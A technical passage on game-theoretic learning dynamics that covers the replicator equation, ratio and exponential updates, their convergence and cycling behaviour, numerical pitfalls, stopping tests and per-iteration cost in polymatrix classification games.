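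Adding 1 to every payoff in the chain game raises the lowest value of $q$ from 1/3 to 0.386, and larger constants bring it closer to the continuous-time value of 0.43. A constant much larger than the payoff differences makes the program very slow. The exponential update needs no constant, because the extra factor cancels when the program rescales the probabilities.

### Matching pennies spirals outwards

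Erdem and Pelillo write that the ratio update has "essentially the same dynamical properties" as the continuous equation. Matching pennies, with payoffs of 2 for the winner and 1 for the loser so that all payoffs are positive, is a counterexample. The closed curves of the standard equation are level curves of a cross-entropy, as *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) illustrates for this game.

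Now write $p = \tfrac12 + a$ for player 1's probability of heads and $q = \tfrac12 + b$ for player 2's. Player 1 earns $1.5 + b$ from heads and $1.5 - b$ from tails, and for player 2 the corresponding payoffs are $1.5 - a$ and $1.5 + a$. For small deviations the ratio update is therefore

$$a \to a + \tfrac13 b, \qquad b \to b - \tfrac13 a.$$

Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, and a third as long as that line. By Pythagoras, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1/9} \approx 1.054$ per step. It almost triples over a full turn, which takes about 20 steps. Each step follows the tangent of a closed curve, so it always lands outside the curve.

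Smaller steps weaken the effect but do not remove it. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.41 per step. With payoffs of 11 and 10, the factor is only 1.0011, but a turn around the equilibrium takes about 132 steps, so the distance still grows by about 16 per cent per turn.

The approximation covers only points near the equilibrium, but relative entropy settles the matter everywhere. If the winner receives $1 + C$ and the loser $C$, and $K = (\tfrac12 + C)^2$, the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the current profile, summed over both players, changes in each step by

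$$\ln(K - 4a^2b^2) - \tfrac12\ln(K - a^2) - \tfrac12\ln(K - b^2).$$

Both $|a|$ and $|b|$ are below 1/2 in the interior, so $4a^2b^2$ is no larger than $a^2$ or $b^2$ and the change is never negative. It is zero only at the equilibrium, so every run that starts elsewhere in the interior moves outwards, whatever the constant. The ratio update is a single step of the adjusted equation, but the adjusted equation spirals inwards in this game. The standard equation, the adjusted equation and the program therefore behave in three different ways.

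The exponential update has the same problem. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) uses relative entropy to show that it moves away from interior equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* proves the same for many-player polymatrix games in which each pair's payoffs add up to a constant and some equilibrium uses every strategy. The continuous equation conserves a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, so each probability stays above a positive bound. Under the exponential update with a constant step size, this sum falls at each step by an amount that depends on how much the payoffs of a player's strategies differ. From any start other than an equilibrium, the profile eventually approaches the boundary, however small the step.

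Large steps can also destabilise an equilibrium that attracts the continuous dynamics. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study one population that plays a two-strategy game where the rarer strategy earns more. If each strategy earns 1 against the other and 0 against itself, the payoff differences match those of Hawk-Dove. The continuous equation then always leads to an even split, as does the generational update for any $\delta$, but the exponential update does so only up to $\eta = 4$. At $\eta = 6$ almost every run settles into alternating between about 7 and 93 per cent. If the two rewards differ, a large enough step produces chaos. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found the same contrast in games where players share resources and each resource gives a lower payoff as more players use it. The linear update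 converges to an equilibrium, while the exponential update can cycle or become chaotic.

Most of Erdem and Pelillo's experiments use symmetric polymatrix games, where Pelillo's result on total support makes their claim much more likely to be true. But they also apply the ratio update to asymmetric similarities, where that result does not hold.

### Choosing the starting point

*Improved Dynamics for the Maximum Common Subgraph Problem* recommends starting from the uniform mixture when there is no better heuristic. That mixture may already be a fixed point, as in Hawk-Dove. In a classification game, the labelled points gradually break the tie. A node whose nearest labelled node is $k$ links away has equal payoffs for all classes until the $k$-th step, so it stays exactly uniform until then. Nodes with no path to a labelled node stay uniform forever, with zero regret and no information about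 their classes.

Vascon, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Graph Transduction Games*, guard against this when they classify images from one collection using labels from another. They link each of the $n$ images to at least its $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor + 1$ nearest neighbours, a number chosen to keep the graph connected.

A small random perturbation also removes the tie, but its speed depends on the step size. Suppose two players receive 1 if they choose the same label and 0 otherwise. If both start with the same small deviation from the even mixture, the ratio update roughly doubles it at each step, so a deviation of $10^{-6}$ reaches 0.1 in about 17 steps. Adding 10 to all payoffs makes the steps smaller, and the same growth takes about 250 steps.

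Prior knowledge can replace the uniform start. Vascon and colleagues tried starting each unlabelled image from the class probabilities of a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. They could not give its top choice probability 1, because a zero stays zero under the update and the run would have returned the classifier's own answer. Very confident priors cause a milder form of this problem. If a classifier gives the right class a probability of $10^{-12}$ and that class earns twice as much as the alternative, the ratio update needs 40 steps to bring it to one half.

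### Probabilities too small to store

Double-precision arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about $5 \times 10^{-324}$ to zero. In the chain game, node 2's payoff from B shrinks together with node 3's probability of B, so node 2's own probability of B falls faster and faster, and the computer rounds it to zero after about 50 steps. The rounding does no harm in this game because B is the worse label.

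Rounding is more harmful when a strategy's probability has to rise again after falling close to zero. Cheung shows that this happens with small steps in two-player games with opposed interests and a single equilibrium that uses every strategy. At least two probabilities fall below any given positive level infinitely often, and each time they rise back above a fixed level. Suppose the computer rounds player 1's probability of heads to zero in matching pennies. Player 1 then always shows tails, and player 2 moves to heads. Nothing changes after that, so the program appears to have converged, but player 1 could gain a full point by switching to heads.

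The remedy is to store the logarithms of the probabilities. The exponential update adds $\eta u_i(h, x_{-i})$ to each logarithm, and the ratio update adds $\ln u_i(h, x_{-i})$. To compute probabilities, the program subtracts the player's largest logarithm from all of them, then exponentiates and rescales. A strategy with a logarithm of $-5{,}000$ gets a computed probability of zero and doesn't affect the other players' payoffs, but its probability can still grow again later. With the ratio update, a payoff that rounds to zero would add minus infinity to the logarithm and permanently delete the strategy. Adding a small positive constant to all payoffs prevents this.

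### When to stop

Most programs stop when the profile barely changes. Vascon and colleagues end their loop when the distance between two successive profiles falls below a tolerance, or after a maximum number of iterations. They say in their abstract that the process terminates at a Nash equilibrium, but neither condition tests whether the final profile is one.

As the chain game showed, a movement test can end a run while a much better strategy is still rare. Adding a positive constant to all payoffs makes the test even less reliable, because it shrinks every movement. If a user adds a million to all payoffs in the chain game, the first step changes $p$ by only about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. A program with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ then stops at once and returns the uniform start, where node 2 could gain 0.5 by changing its strategy.

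Adding a constant to the payoffs does not change regret, but small regret at one step does not mean that the process has settled. In matching pennies with payoffs of 2 and 1, a profile at distance 0.01 from the equilibrium has regret of about 0.01 or less, but 44 steps later the distance is about 0.1. If an approximate equilibrium is enough, it is therefore better to keep the profile with the lowest regret so far, because the last one may have higher regret.

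Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, combine both tests. They study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code, and ask which equilibrium a single population of such programs reaches under the replicator equation. They draw 1,000 starting mixtures uniformly at random and check each run at time 100,000 and at half that time. A run passes only if, at both times, no strategy earns more than $10^{-6}$ above the average and every strategy either has a share below $10^{-6}$ or earns within $10^{-6}$ of the average. The same strategies must also fall into each group at both times, and every share must have changed by less than $10^{-6}$ between them.

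Runs that fail, and runs that pass while some rare strategy is still slowly growing, continue to time $10^7$ and then $10^9$. Each end point is then compared with an exactly computed list of all the game's equilibria and accepted only if it lies within $10^{-4}$ of one of them. Computing such a list is infeasible for games with many players, but the rest of the procedure can still be used.

Even so, in one version of the game with ten programs, 23 of the 1,000 runs were still at full defection at time $10^9$. Full defection is an equilibrium, so these profiles would pass a regret test. But a program that cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too has an advantage there, because it cooperates with copies of itself. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 2, so at a share $x$ the advantage is about $2x$ and the share grows at a rate of about $2x^2$. Starting from $10^{-10}$,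 the program would need about five billion time units to take over.

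## When the iteration settles and when it does not

Whether a run settles depends on the game. Symmetric polymatrix games are the best understood, because the two players in each pair receive equal payoffs, so some quantity never falls during the run.

### A potential for symmetric games

Let $W(x)$ be the sum over all pairs of the payoff that both members of the pair receive:

$$W(x) = \sum_{i<j} x_i^{\top} A_{ij}\, x_j .$$

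The total payoff of all players is $2W$. Only the pairs that contain player $i$ depend on $x_i$, so the derivative of $W$ with respect to $x_{ih}$ is $u_i(h, x_{-i})$. Under the replicator equation this gives

$$\dot W = \sum_i\sum_h u_i(h,x_{-i})\,\dot x_{ih} = \sum_i\sum_h x_{ih}\big(u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big)^2 .$$

The inner sum is the variance of player $i$'s payoffs across the strategies in use. $W$ therefore rises everywhere except at fixed points. In the coordination game, each player's payoffs have a variance of 1/16 at the uniform start, so $W$ rises from 3/4 at an initial rate of 1/8.

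$W$ is a potential because when one player alone changes strategy, $W$ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The calculation works for any game with a potential. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) extends it to weighted potential games, where the change in the potential is proportional to the change in the player's payoff, with a separate constant for each player.

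A potential also makes equilibria easier to recognise. Erdem and Pelillo note that in a symmetric polymatrix game every local maximum of $W$ is a Nash equilibrium. The process may not find the highest one. If both players of the coordination game start with probability 0.2 on A, they end at B, where $W$ is 1, compared with 2 at A. Erdem and Pelillo cite earlier experiments on a related problem, in which runs often reached optimal or near-optimal solutions.

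### The Baum–Eagon inequality

Under symmetry, non-negative payoffs and positive averages, the ratio update never lowers $W$, even though it takes long steps, which can in general overshoot a maximum. This follows from an inequality that Baum and Eagon proved in 1967 for polynomials with non-negative coefficients, whose variables are non-negative and fall into groups that each sum to one. If each variable is multiplied by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it, and each group is then rescaled to sum to one, the polynomial's value rises unless no variable changes. For $W$ the derivatives are the payoffs, so this step is the ratio update, which has no step size to tune.

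The original theorem also required all terms to have the same degree. Baum and Sell removed that condition a year later. This matters for classification because a labelled player turns a product of two probabilities into a single probability, which lowers the degree of that term.

The proof is short. Let $x'$ be the profile after one step. $W$ is a sum of terms, each a payoff times two probabilities, so $W(x')/W(x)$ is a weighted average of the factors by which the terms grow. The weights are the terms' shares of $W(x)$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the logarithm of a term's growth is the sum of $\ln(x'_{ih}/x_{ih})$ over its two probabilities. Collecting everything that multiplies $\ln(x'_{ih}/x_{ih})$ gives $x_{ih}u_i(h,x_{-i})/W(x)$, which equals $u_i(x)\,x'_{ih}/W(x)$ by the definition of the update. Hence

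$$\ln\frac{W(x')}{W(x)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)}{W(x)} \sum_h x'_{ih}\ln\frac{x'_{ih}}{x_{ih}} .$$

The inner sum is the relative entropy between player $i$'s new and old strategies, which is positive unless they are equal.

In the chain of four nodes, $W$ is $p + pq + (1-p)(1-q) + \tfrac12(1-q)$. Its values along the ratio update from the uniform start are 1.25, 1.5, 1.571, 1.638 and 1.722. On the continuum of equilibria where node 3 chooses B, $W$ is 1.5. A run that has passed 1.5 can no longer reach the continuum, so after two steps it is certain that this run will end with both nodes choosing A, where $W$ is 2.

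The exponential update raises $W$ only if its steps are small enough. With large steps it can alternate or become chaotic, as the previous section described, but the ratio update can do neither here.

### Convergence to a single profile

The inequality forces the steps to shrink towards zero and makes every limit point a fixed point. If the fixed points are isolated, the run therefore converges to one of them. If they form a continuum, as in the chain, the run might drift along it forever in ever smaller steps, even though the potential rises. Losert and Akin excluded this in 1983 for a single population with symmetric payoffs, in both discrete and continuous time.

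With one population per player and strictly positive payoffs, a standard argument for gradient methods leads to the same conclusion. If we measure the length of a step by the change in the square roots of the probabilities, the Baum–Eagon bound implies that each step raises $W$ by at least a constant times the square of its length. The length is also at least a constant times the slope of $W$ where the step begins. Łojasiewicz's inequality, which holds for all polynomials, limits how flat $W$ can be while it is below its limiting value. The total length of the run is therefore finite, so the run has a single limit. If the run starts in the interior, this limit is a Nash equilibrium by the theorem on interior limits.

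So for symmetric polymatrix games the ratio update always settles, and always at an equilibrium. The argument does not bound the number of steps.

### Erdem and Pelillo's asymmetric graphs

Without symmetry, $W$ is no longer a potential. Erdem and Pelillo point out that their method then has no Lyapunov function (a function that changes in only one direction along every run), so it is not guaranteed to converge. In their tests on asymmetric data, the method converged on SCOP, a set of 451 proteins in five structural classes, with similarities computed from sequence-search scores. It failed to converge on all the other datasets, which were Cora and Citeseer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations, and WebKB, a collection of web pages from four universities linked by hyperlinks.

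The failures stopped when Erdem and Pelillo replaced the links with the transition probabilities of a random walk. The walker follows a random link out of the current document with probability 0.99 and jumps to a random document with probability 0.01.

The lack of a potential does not explain these failures well. The random-walk probabilities are still asymmetric, so switching to them did not restore a potential, and the SCOP similarities are asymmetric too. Converting links to transition probabilities divides each document's payoffs by its number of links, and rescaling one player's payoffs does not affect the ratio update. For any document with outgoing links, the only change that affected the update was therefore the 1 per cent jump, which gives the document a positive payoff from every class in use.

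The likely cause is the division by zero described earlier, which occurs at documents without outgoing links. Most programs store the result as "not a number", and the error spreads to every document that links to an affected one, directly or through other documents. Citeseer has 4,732 links for 3,312 documents, so it very likely contains documents without outgoing links. The SCOP similarities come from a formula that is positive for every pair, so this division by zero cannot occur there.

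WebKB is another reason to think the zeros are the cause. Its task has only two classes, student pages and others. The more likely a document's neighbours are to be student pages, the larger that class's payoff advantage for the document. Systems whose influences are all positive in this way are called cooperative, and a standard theorem shows that continuous cooperative systems, symmetric or not, have no attracting cycles.

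### Cycles whose average converges

In a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, even the continuous equation fails to settle. The conserved sum of logarithms described earlier stops any interior trajectory that starts away from the equilibrium from approaching either the equilibrium or the boundary. Papadimitriou and Piliouras combine this with the conservation of volume and use a theorem of Poincaré to show that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. In matching pennies the trajectories are closed curves, so they return exactly, but in larger games they need not.

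The average of the profile over time does converge. From a uniform start over $c$ strategies, each player's average payoff over a run of length $t$ falls short of the best fixed strategy by at most $\ln c/t$, as an earlier section showed. Suppose now that the payoffs of all players always add up to the same constant, and that the game is a polymatrix game. Each player's payoff is linear in the strategies of the others, so a pure strategy earns as much against the opponents' average strategies as it earned on average over the run. Adding up the shortfalls gives

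$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\max_h u_i(h,\bar x_{-i}) - u_i(\bar x)\Big) \le \frac{n\ln c}{t},$$

where $\bar x$ is the profile of time averages. With two players, ten strategies each and 1,000 time units, the regret of the average profile is below 0.005. The bound doesn't require an equilibrium that uses every strategy.

In discrete steps the profile spirals outwards, but its average remains useful. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the exponential update with step size $\eta$ has an average shortfall of at most $\ln c/(\eta T) + \eta/8$ per player after $T$ steps. A program for such games should therefore return the running average instead of the last profile.

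Papadimitriou and Piliouras object that the average poorly describes what the players do. This objection matters when the dynamics is a model of behaviour, but it matters less when the aim is to compute an equilibrium, because the average profile is then an acceptable answer whatever path led to it.

### A three-player game where the average fails too

Averages do not help in general. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, discuss a game that Jordan introduced in 1993, in which three players sit in a circle and choose A or B. Each player wants to differ from the next one. Let a player earn 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise, and let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses A. This is an asymmetric polymatrix game, and its replicator equations are

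$$\dot x_i = x_i(1-x_i)(1-2x_{i+1}),$$

where player 4 means player 1. The only equilibrium is the even mixture for everyone, since three players in a circle cannot all differ from their successors. Near it, a common deviation of all three players shrinks like $e^{-t/2}$, but every other deviation grows like $e^{t/4}$ while it rotates.

Almost every run ends up close to a cycle of six pure profiles:

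ABB → AAB → BAB → BAA → BBA → ABA → ABB

At each of them, one player matches the next player and gains 1 by switching, which leads to the next profile in the list.

The length of each stay follows from the log-odds $\ln\big(x_i/(1-x_i)\big)$, which rise at a rate of almost 1 while the next player is near B and fall at the same rate while the next player is near A. Suppose that, when the run reaches a new profile, the player who will switch next has log-odds of size $a$ and the player who will switch after that has log-odds of size $b$. The stay lasts for a time $a$, during which the other player's log-odds grow to $a+b$, so the next stay lasts $a+b$. The stays therefore last $a$, $a+b$, $2a+b$ and so on, where each later one is the sum of the previous two, as with Fibonacci numbers. Each stay is eventually about 1.618 times as long as the one before, and a full turn takes about 18 times as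 long as the previous one.

A program that stops when the probabilities barely change would soon stop at one of the six profiles, where the regret is almost 1. The time average does not converge either. It keeps swinging from one side to another, because each stay, by the time it ends, accounts for 38 per cent of all the time so far. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved this kind of behaviour for this game and for a two-player game with three strategies per player that Shapley published in 1964.

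The total payoff is higher on the cycle than in equilibrium. Two of the three players succeed at every profile on the cycle, for a total of 2, while the equilibrium, an even mixture, yields 3/2. With other payoffs the gap can be much larger.

### More players, less convergence

The examples so far are small and hand-picked. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew games at random and asked how often learning settles. Their rule is the deterministic version of experience-weighted attraction, a model that economists fitted to people's behaviour in simple games:

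$$x_{ih}(t+1) \propto x_{ih}(t)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta u_i(h,x_{-i}(t))} .$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the exponential update. A positive $\alpha$ makes players gradually forget old payoffs, which pulls them towards the uniform mixture. Sanders and colleagues study the limit of small $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters.

They draw the payoffs from a normal distribution with a parameter $\Gamma$ that sets how far the players' interests agree. At $\Gamma = -1$ the game is zero-sum, at 0 the payoffs are independent, and at the largest possible value, the number of players minus one, everyone always receives the same payoff. Their examples with three players, 20 strategies each and $\beta = 0.05$ cover a wide range of behaviour:

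| Γ | Memory loss α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | Quick convergence to a fixed point |
| −0.5 | 0.038 | Regular cycle with a long period |
| −0.5 | 0.037 | Chaos confined to a few dimensions |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | Chaos in many dimensions |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Long chaotic phase, then sudden convergence |

In the most chaotic case, a single strategy's probability varies over time by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. A program that deletes rare strategies would therefore change the course of the run.

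Simulating games with many players is impractical because ten players with ten strategies each need 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues instead consider games with very many strategies and calculate the range of parameters in which learning always converges to one fixed point. That range shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

This result is unfavorable for the replicator equation, which has no memory loss to damp it. Opper and Diederich had also found regions where the replicator equation does not settle in large random games. But players whose interests agree can still converge outside the range of guaranteed convergence, though the starting point determines which of many fixed points they reach. The random games also have no structure, whereas most applications with many players use polymatrix games. These are often symmetric, in which case the potential excludes chaos.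 With memory loss, the fixed points are not exact Nash equilibria, because forgetting keeps even bad strategies in use.

### Could a different rule always converge?

The replicator equation fails on some games, and so does every other rule in a large class. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled dynamics converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. A dynamics is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on the current profile and that player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. The replicator equation and best-reply dynamics are both uncoupled.

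*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the proof for games like the one with three players in a circle. Suppose player $i$ earns $a_i$ instead of 1 for playing A against B, where $a_i$ is close to 1. Player $i$ is indifferent when $x_{i+1} = a_i/(1+a_i)$, so each player's equilibrium strategy depends on another player's payoff.

If we fix $a_i$ and vary the other two numbers, the equilibrium values of $x_i$ and $x_{i-1}$ change, while $x_{i+1}$ stays the same. At each of these equilibria $x_i$ must not change over time, and an uncoupled player uses the same rule in all of these games. The speed of $x_i$ is therefore zero along a surface, and near an equilibrium it does not respond to small changes in $x_i$. The same holds for each player, so the matrix that describes the motion near the equilibrium has zeros on its diagonal.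 The real parts of its eigenvalues therefore add up to zero and cannot all be negative. Convergence would require them all to be negative if the rule is smooth and its linear approximation decides stability. The volume argument for the replicator equation rests on the same zero diagonal.

The theorem covers deterministic rules whose only state is the current profile, so extra memory might offer a way out. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, add a filter to the accumulated payoffs in the replicator equation, for a single population. Such filters can stabilise interior equilibria in some games, but not all. Take the mixed equilibrium of the one-population coordination game, from which small deviations grow at a rate of $\lambda = 2/3$ without a filter. With a filter whose response to a signal of the form $e^{st}$ is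 $g(s)$, a deviation can grow at rate $s$ if

$$\lambda\Big(\frac1s + g(s)\Big) = 1 .$$

The left side is very large for small positive $s$ and falls to zero for large $s$, so some positive $s$ solves the equation. This holds for every filter that is stable by itself and does not pass payoffs on instantly. In the coordination game this matters little, because the two pure equilibria still attract. Abdelraouf and colleagues also show that a version with memory loss can stabilise a logit equilibrium, which is close to a Nash equilibrium but not identical to one.

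*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-player game with three strategies each for which no dynamics, coupled or uncoupled, converges to the Nash equilibria in a strong sense. Convergence in this sense requires a Lyapunov function that takes one value on each connected set of equilibria. The equilibria of the game form a single closed loop. If every profile moved steadily towards the loop, the dynamics would shrink the space of profiles, which has no hole, onto a set that has one, which is topologically impossible. The three-player minority game also has a loop of equilibria, but the remaining trajectories can end at a separate unstable equilibrium.

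This game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost all games have no such ties. Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria, which holds for a set of games with positive volume once the permitted regret is small enough. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) extends topological arguments to games with non-concave payoffs and a weaker kind of equilibrium.

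Biggar and colleagues show that the strong sense of convergence is essential to the theorem about exact equilibria. A rule that moves in a straight line from every point towards one chosen equilibrium converges in every game, but computing its direction requires knowing the equilibrium. If a program could compute the direction quickly, one query would give a line through the equilibrium. They prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes polynomial time, so P would equal PPAD.

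They treat another convergent rule in the same way. It divides the space of profiles into slabs, each with its own target equilibrium, and blends the directions near the boundaries. If this rule could be computed quickly, NP would equal RP, and fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. They also consider any convergent rule that has a Lyapunov function. If a program could quickly compute both the step and the function, PPAD would equal CLS, a smaller class of problems that can be solved by following a function downhill. Few researchers expect either equality.

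Their conjecture drops these special assumptions and covers every convergent rule whose steps take polynomial time. The usual proof would treat the rule as a black box, querying its steps at a few profiles and computing an equilibrium from the answers. Biggar and colleagues show that, unless P = PPAD, this approach fails because an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step along a well-known dynamics. The algorithm could have computed these steps without the rule, and after polynomially many queries the adversary can still extend its answers to a rule that converges.

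The conjecture appears to be open as of early December 2026. Proving outright that no such rule exists would be even harder. If P equaled PPAD, moving straight to an equilibrium would be such a rule, so the proof would have to show that P differs from PPAD, and therefore from NP. Computational Complexity advised readers in December not to expect AI to settle that question soon.

### Certifying a single run

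These limits concern all games and all starting points, but a user can sometimes prove that a particular run on one game will converge. A simple test works for strict equilibria with any number of players. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that any player who deviates alone from the equilibrium loses at least $m$. If the other players' combined probability of deviating is below $m/(1+m)$, the equilibrium strategy is still a player's best choice, because the expected gain of at least $m$ when nobody else deviates outweighs the expected loss of at most 1 when somebody does. Each player's probability of playing the equilibrium strategy then rises, so the condition continues to hold and the run converges. This is true for the continuous equation and both discrete updates. With eleven players and $m = 0.5$, the condition holds if each player plays the equilibrium strategy with probability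 above 0.967.

Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, certifies many more starting points by letting one player's strong position make up for another's weak one. In two-player games with two strategies the method finds every starting point that leads to the target. In the coordination game, define

$$h(p) = \pm\ln\frac{4/27}{p(1-p)^2},$$

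with a plus sign if $p$ is above 1/3 and a minus sign if it is below. The profile converges to A for both players exactly if $h(p) + h(q) > 0$. At $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$ the values are $-0.146$ and $0.170$, which confirms the earlier result that this run goes to A. At $q = 0.48$ the sum is negative, and the run goes to B.

With more strategies, Hirota replaces each exact payoff difference with the lowest value it could take, given how likely the target strategy is compared with its alternatives. The test is then sufficient but no longer necessary. One example extends rock-paper-scissors with a coordination option that pays each player 2 if both choose it and 0 to a player who chooses it alone. The game has no potential function, and some interior starts converge to the rock-paper-scissors mixture instead of to coordination. Hirota certifies a start at which player 1 coordinates with probability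 only 0.1 and player 2 with probability 0.964. Player 2's probability of coordinating falls at first, because coordinating is then player 2's worst option, and later recovers.

In Hirota's random games, the share of successful starts that the test certifies at the outset drops quickly as strategies are added, but the test still helps later in a run. With four to six strategies, runs passed it after about 70 per cent of the time they needed to reach a region where both players already favour the target. With a refined version, they passed after 40 per cent of that time. Hirota extends the method to more players and to the exponential update with small steps, but it cannot certify a mixed equilibrium.

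### Attractors instead of equilibria

For runs that never settle, Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose the chain recurrent set as a description of the profiles a run approaches. A profile belongs to this set if a run that starts there could return to it with the help of rounding errors, however small. By a theorem of Conley, every trajectory of every dynamics approaches this set. In potential games it consists of only the fixed points. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, arbitrarily small errors can carry a run from any closed curve to any other, so the set is the whole space and doesn't narrow down where a run goes.

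Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, define a graph whose nodes are the pure profiles, with an arrow from one profile to another if a single player gains by making the change. If there are no ties, a pure equilibrium is a node without outgoing arrows. A sink equilibrium is a group of profiles that lead to one another by arrows, with no arrow out of the group. Every attractor of the replicator equation, meaning a set that draws in all nearby trajectories, contains a sink equilibrium. In the three-player game above, the six profiles of the cycle form the only sink equilibrium.

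Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle which is also a sink equilibrium is always an attractor, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Small changes to the payoffs will therefore not make the three-player game settle. Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a polynomial-time test, based on the eigenvalues of a matrix, for whether other cycles of pure profiles are attractors. In the three-player game, the corresponding matrix turns the sizes $(a, b)$ into $(a+b, a)$. Its largest eigenvalue is about 1.618, and the cycle is an attractor because this exceeds 1.

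The whole graph has $c^n$ nodes, so a program cannot search it for a game with thousands of players, but it can check a single suspected cycle. If a long run keeps moving between a few nearly pure profiles, the program can list them and test each player's alternatives at each one. In the three-player game this takes 18 comparisons. Six of the changes raise the player's payoff, and all six lead to another profile on the list, so the run will not leave the cycle and more iterations will not help.

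## The cost of one iteration

Each iteration computes the expected payoff of every player's pure strategies against the current profile, then adjusts the probabilities. The adjustment takes little work. With 1,000 players and ten strategies each, the ratio update multiplies 10,000 probabilities by their payoffs and rescales each player's ten probabilities to sum to 1. Computing the 10,000 payoffs can take anything from a few hundred thousand multiplications to more than any computer could perform, depending on how the program represents the game.

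### The full payoff table

To find what player $i$ earns from strategy $h$, a program goes through all $c^{n-1}$ combinations of the other players' choices, multiplies each payoff by the probability of its combination and adds up the results. It does this for each of the $nc$ pairs of player and strategy, so one step reads all $n c^n$ entries of the payoff table once. That is about 10.5 million entries for ten players with four strategies each, and about $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ for twenty players.

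A program averages player $i$'s table over the last opponent's mixed strategy, which leaves a table $c$ times smaller, and repeats this until only player $i$'s own strategies remain. Computing the probability of each combination separately would multiply the work by about $n$. With four strategies, the smaller tables add at most a third to the work. At a billion multiplications per second, a step takes about 14 milliseconds for ten players and about eight hours for twenty.

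Without some structure in the payoffs, the expected-payoff sum has to include every combination of strategies, so the time it takes is exponential in the number of players even in the best case. Bhat and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*, make this point about a very similar sum, the bottleneck of a leading continuation method. They put the practical limit of that method at roughly five to ten players and as many strategies.

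### Polymatrix games

If players interact only in pairs, player $i$'s payoff from $h$ is a sum of $(n-1)c$ products, one for each strategy of each opponent. There are $nc$ such payoffs, so computing them all takes $n(n-1)c^2$ products, or roughly $n^2c^2$. The pair matrices together have the same number of entries. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) gives the same count. For twenty players with four strategies each, $n(n-1)c^2$ is 6,080.

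Erdem and Pelillo's classification game is cheaper still. Two data points earn their similarity $w_{ij}$ if they choose the same class and nothing otherwise, so each pair matrix is a single weight times the identity matrix. The sum over the opponent's strategies then has only one term:

$$u_i(h, x_{-i}) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, x_{jh} .$$

If $W$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of weights and $X$ is the $n \times c$ matrix of probabilities, the matrix product $WX$ gives all the payoffs and takes $n^2c$ multiplications. If most of the weights are zero, the program can store only the non-zero ones. A step then takes about $Ec$ multiplications, where $E$ is the number of non-zero weights and a link that affects both players' payoffs counts twice. For 1,000 players with ten strategies each, a step takes about $10^8$ multiplications with general pair matrices, $10^7$ with single weights, and $2 \times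 10^5$ with single weights and 20 neighbours per player.

Erdem and Pelillo kept only each point's 20 nearest neighbours in their tests on images and newsgroup articles. For the 3,970 articles and four classes, this reduces a step from 63 million multiplications to about 318,000. For the 451 proteins they used the full similarity matrix, since a step then takes only about a million multiplications.

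An implementation can lose this saving by filling in the zeros of the matrix. The random walk that stopped the failures on the link data sets jumps to a random document 1 per cent of the time, which makes every entry positive. On Cora, with 2,708 papers and seven classes, a step with the full matrix takes 51 million multiplications. But the jump adds the same amount to every paper's payoff for a given class, 0.01 times the average probability of that class. The program can compute these seven numbers once per step and add them to the payoffs from the 5,429 citations, for a total of about 76,000 operations. Similarly, if a game needs a constant to make its payoffs positive, the program should add it to the computed payoffs, not to the matrix.

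### Where $O(kcn^2)$ applies

Erdem and Pelillo give the total running time of their method as $O(kcn^2)$, where $k$ is the number of iterations. This is correct for their game, but only because its pair matrices are identity matrices. For the general pair matrices they start with, the running time is $O(kc^2n^2)$. The extra factor of $c$ matters little with four classes, but with hundreds of strategies it can make a run infeasible.

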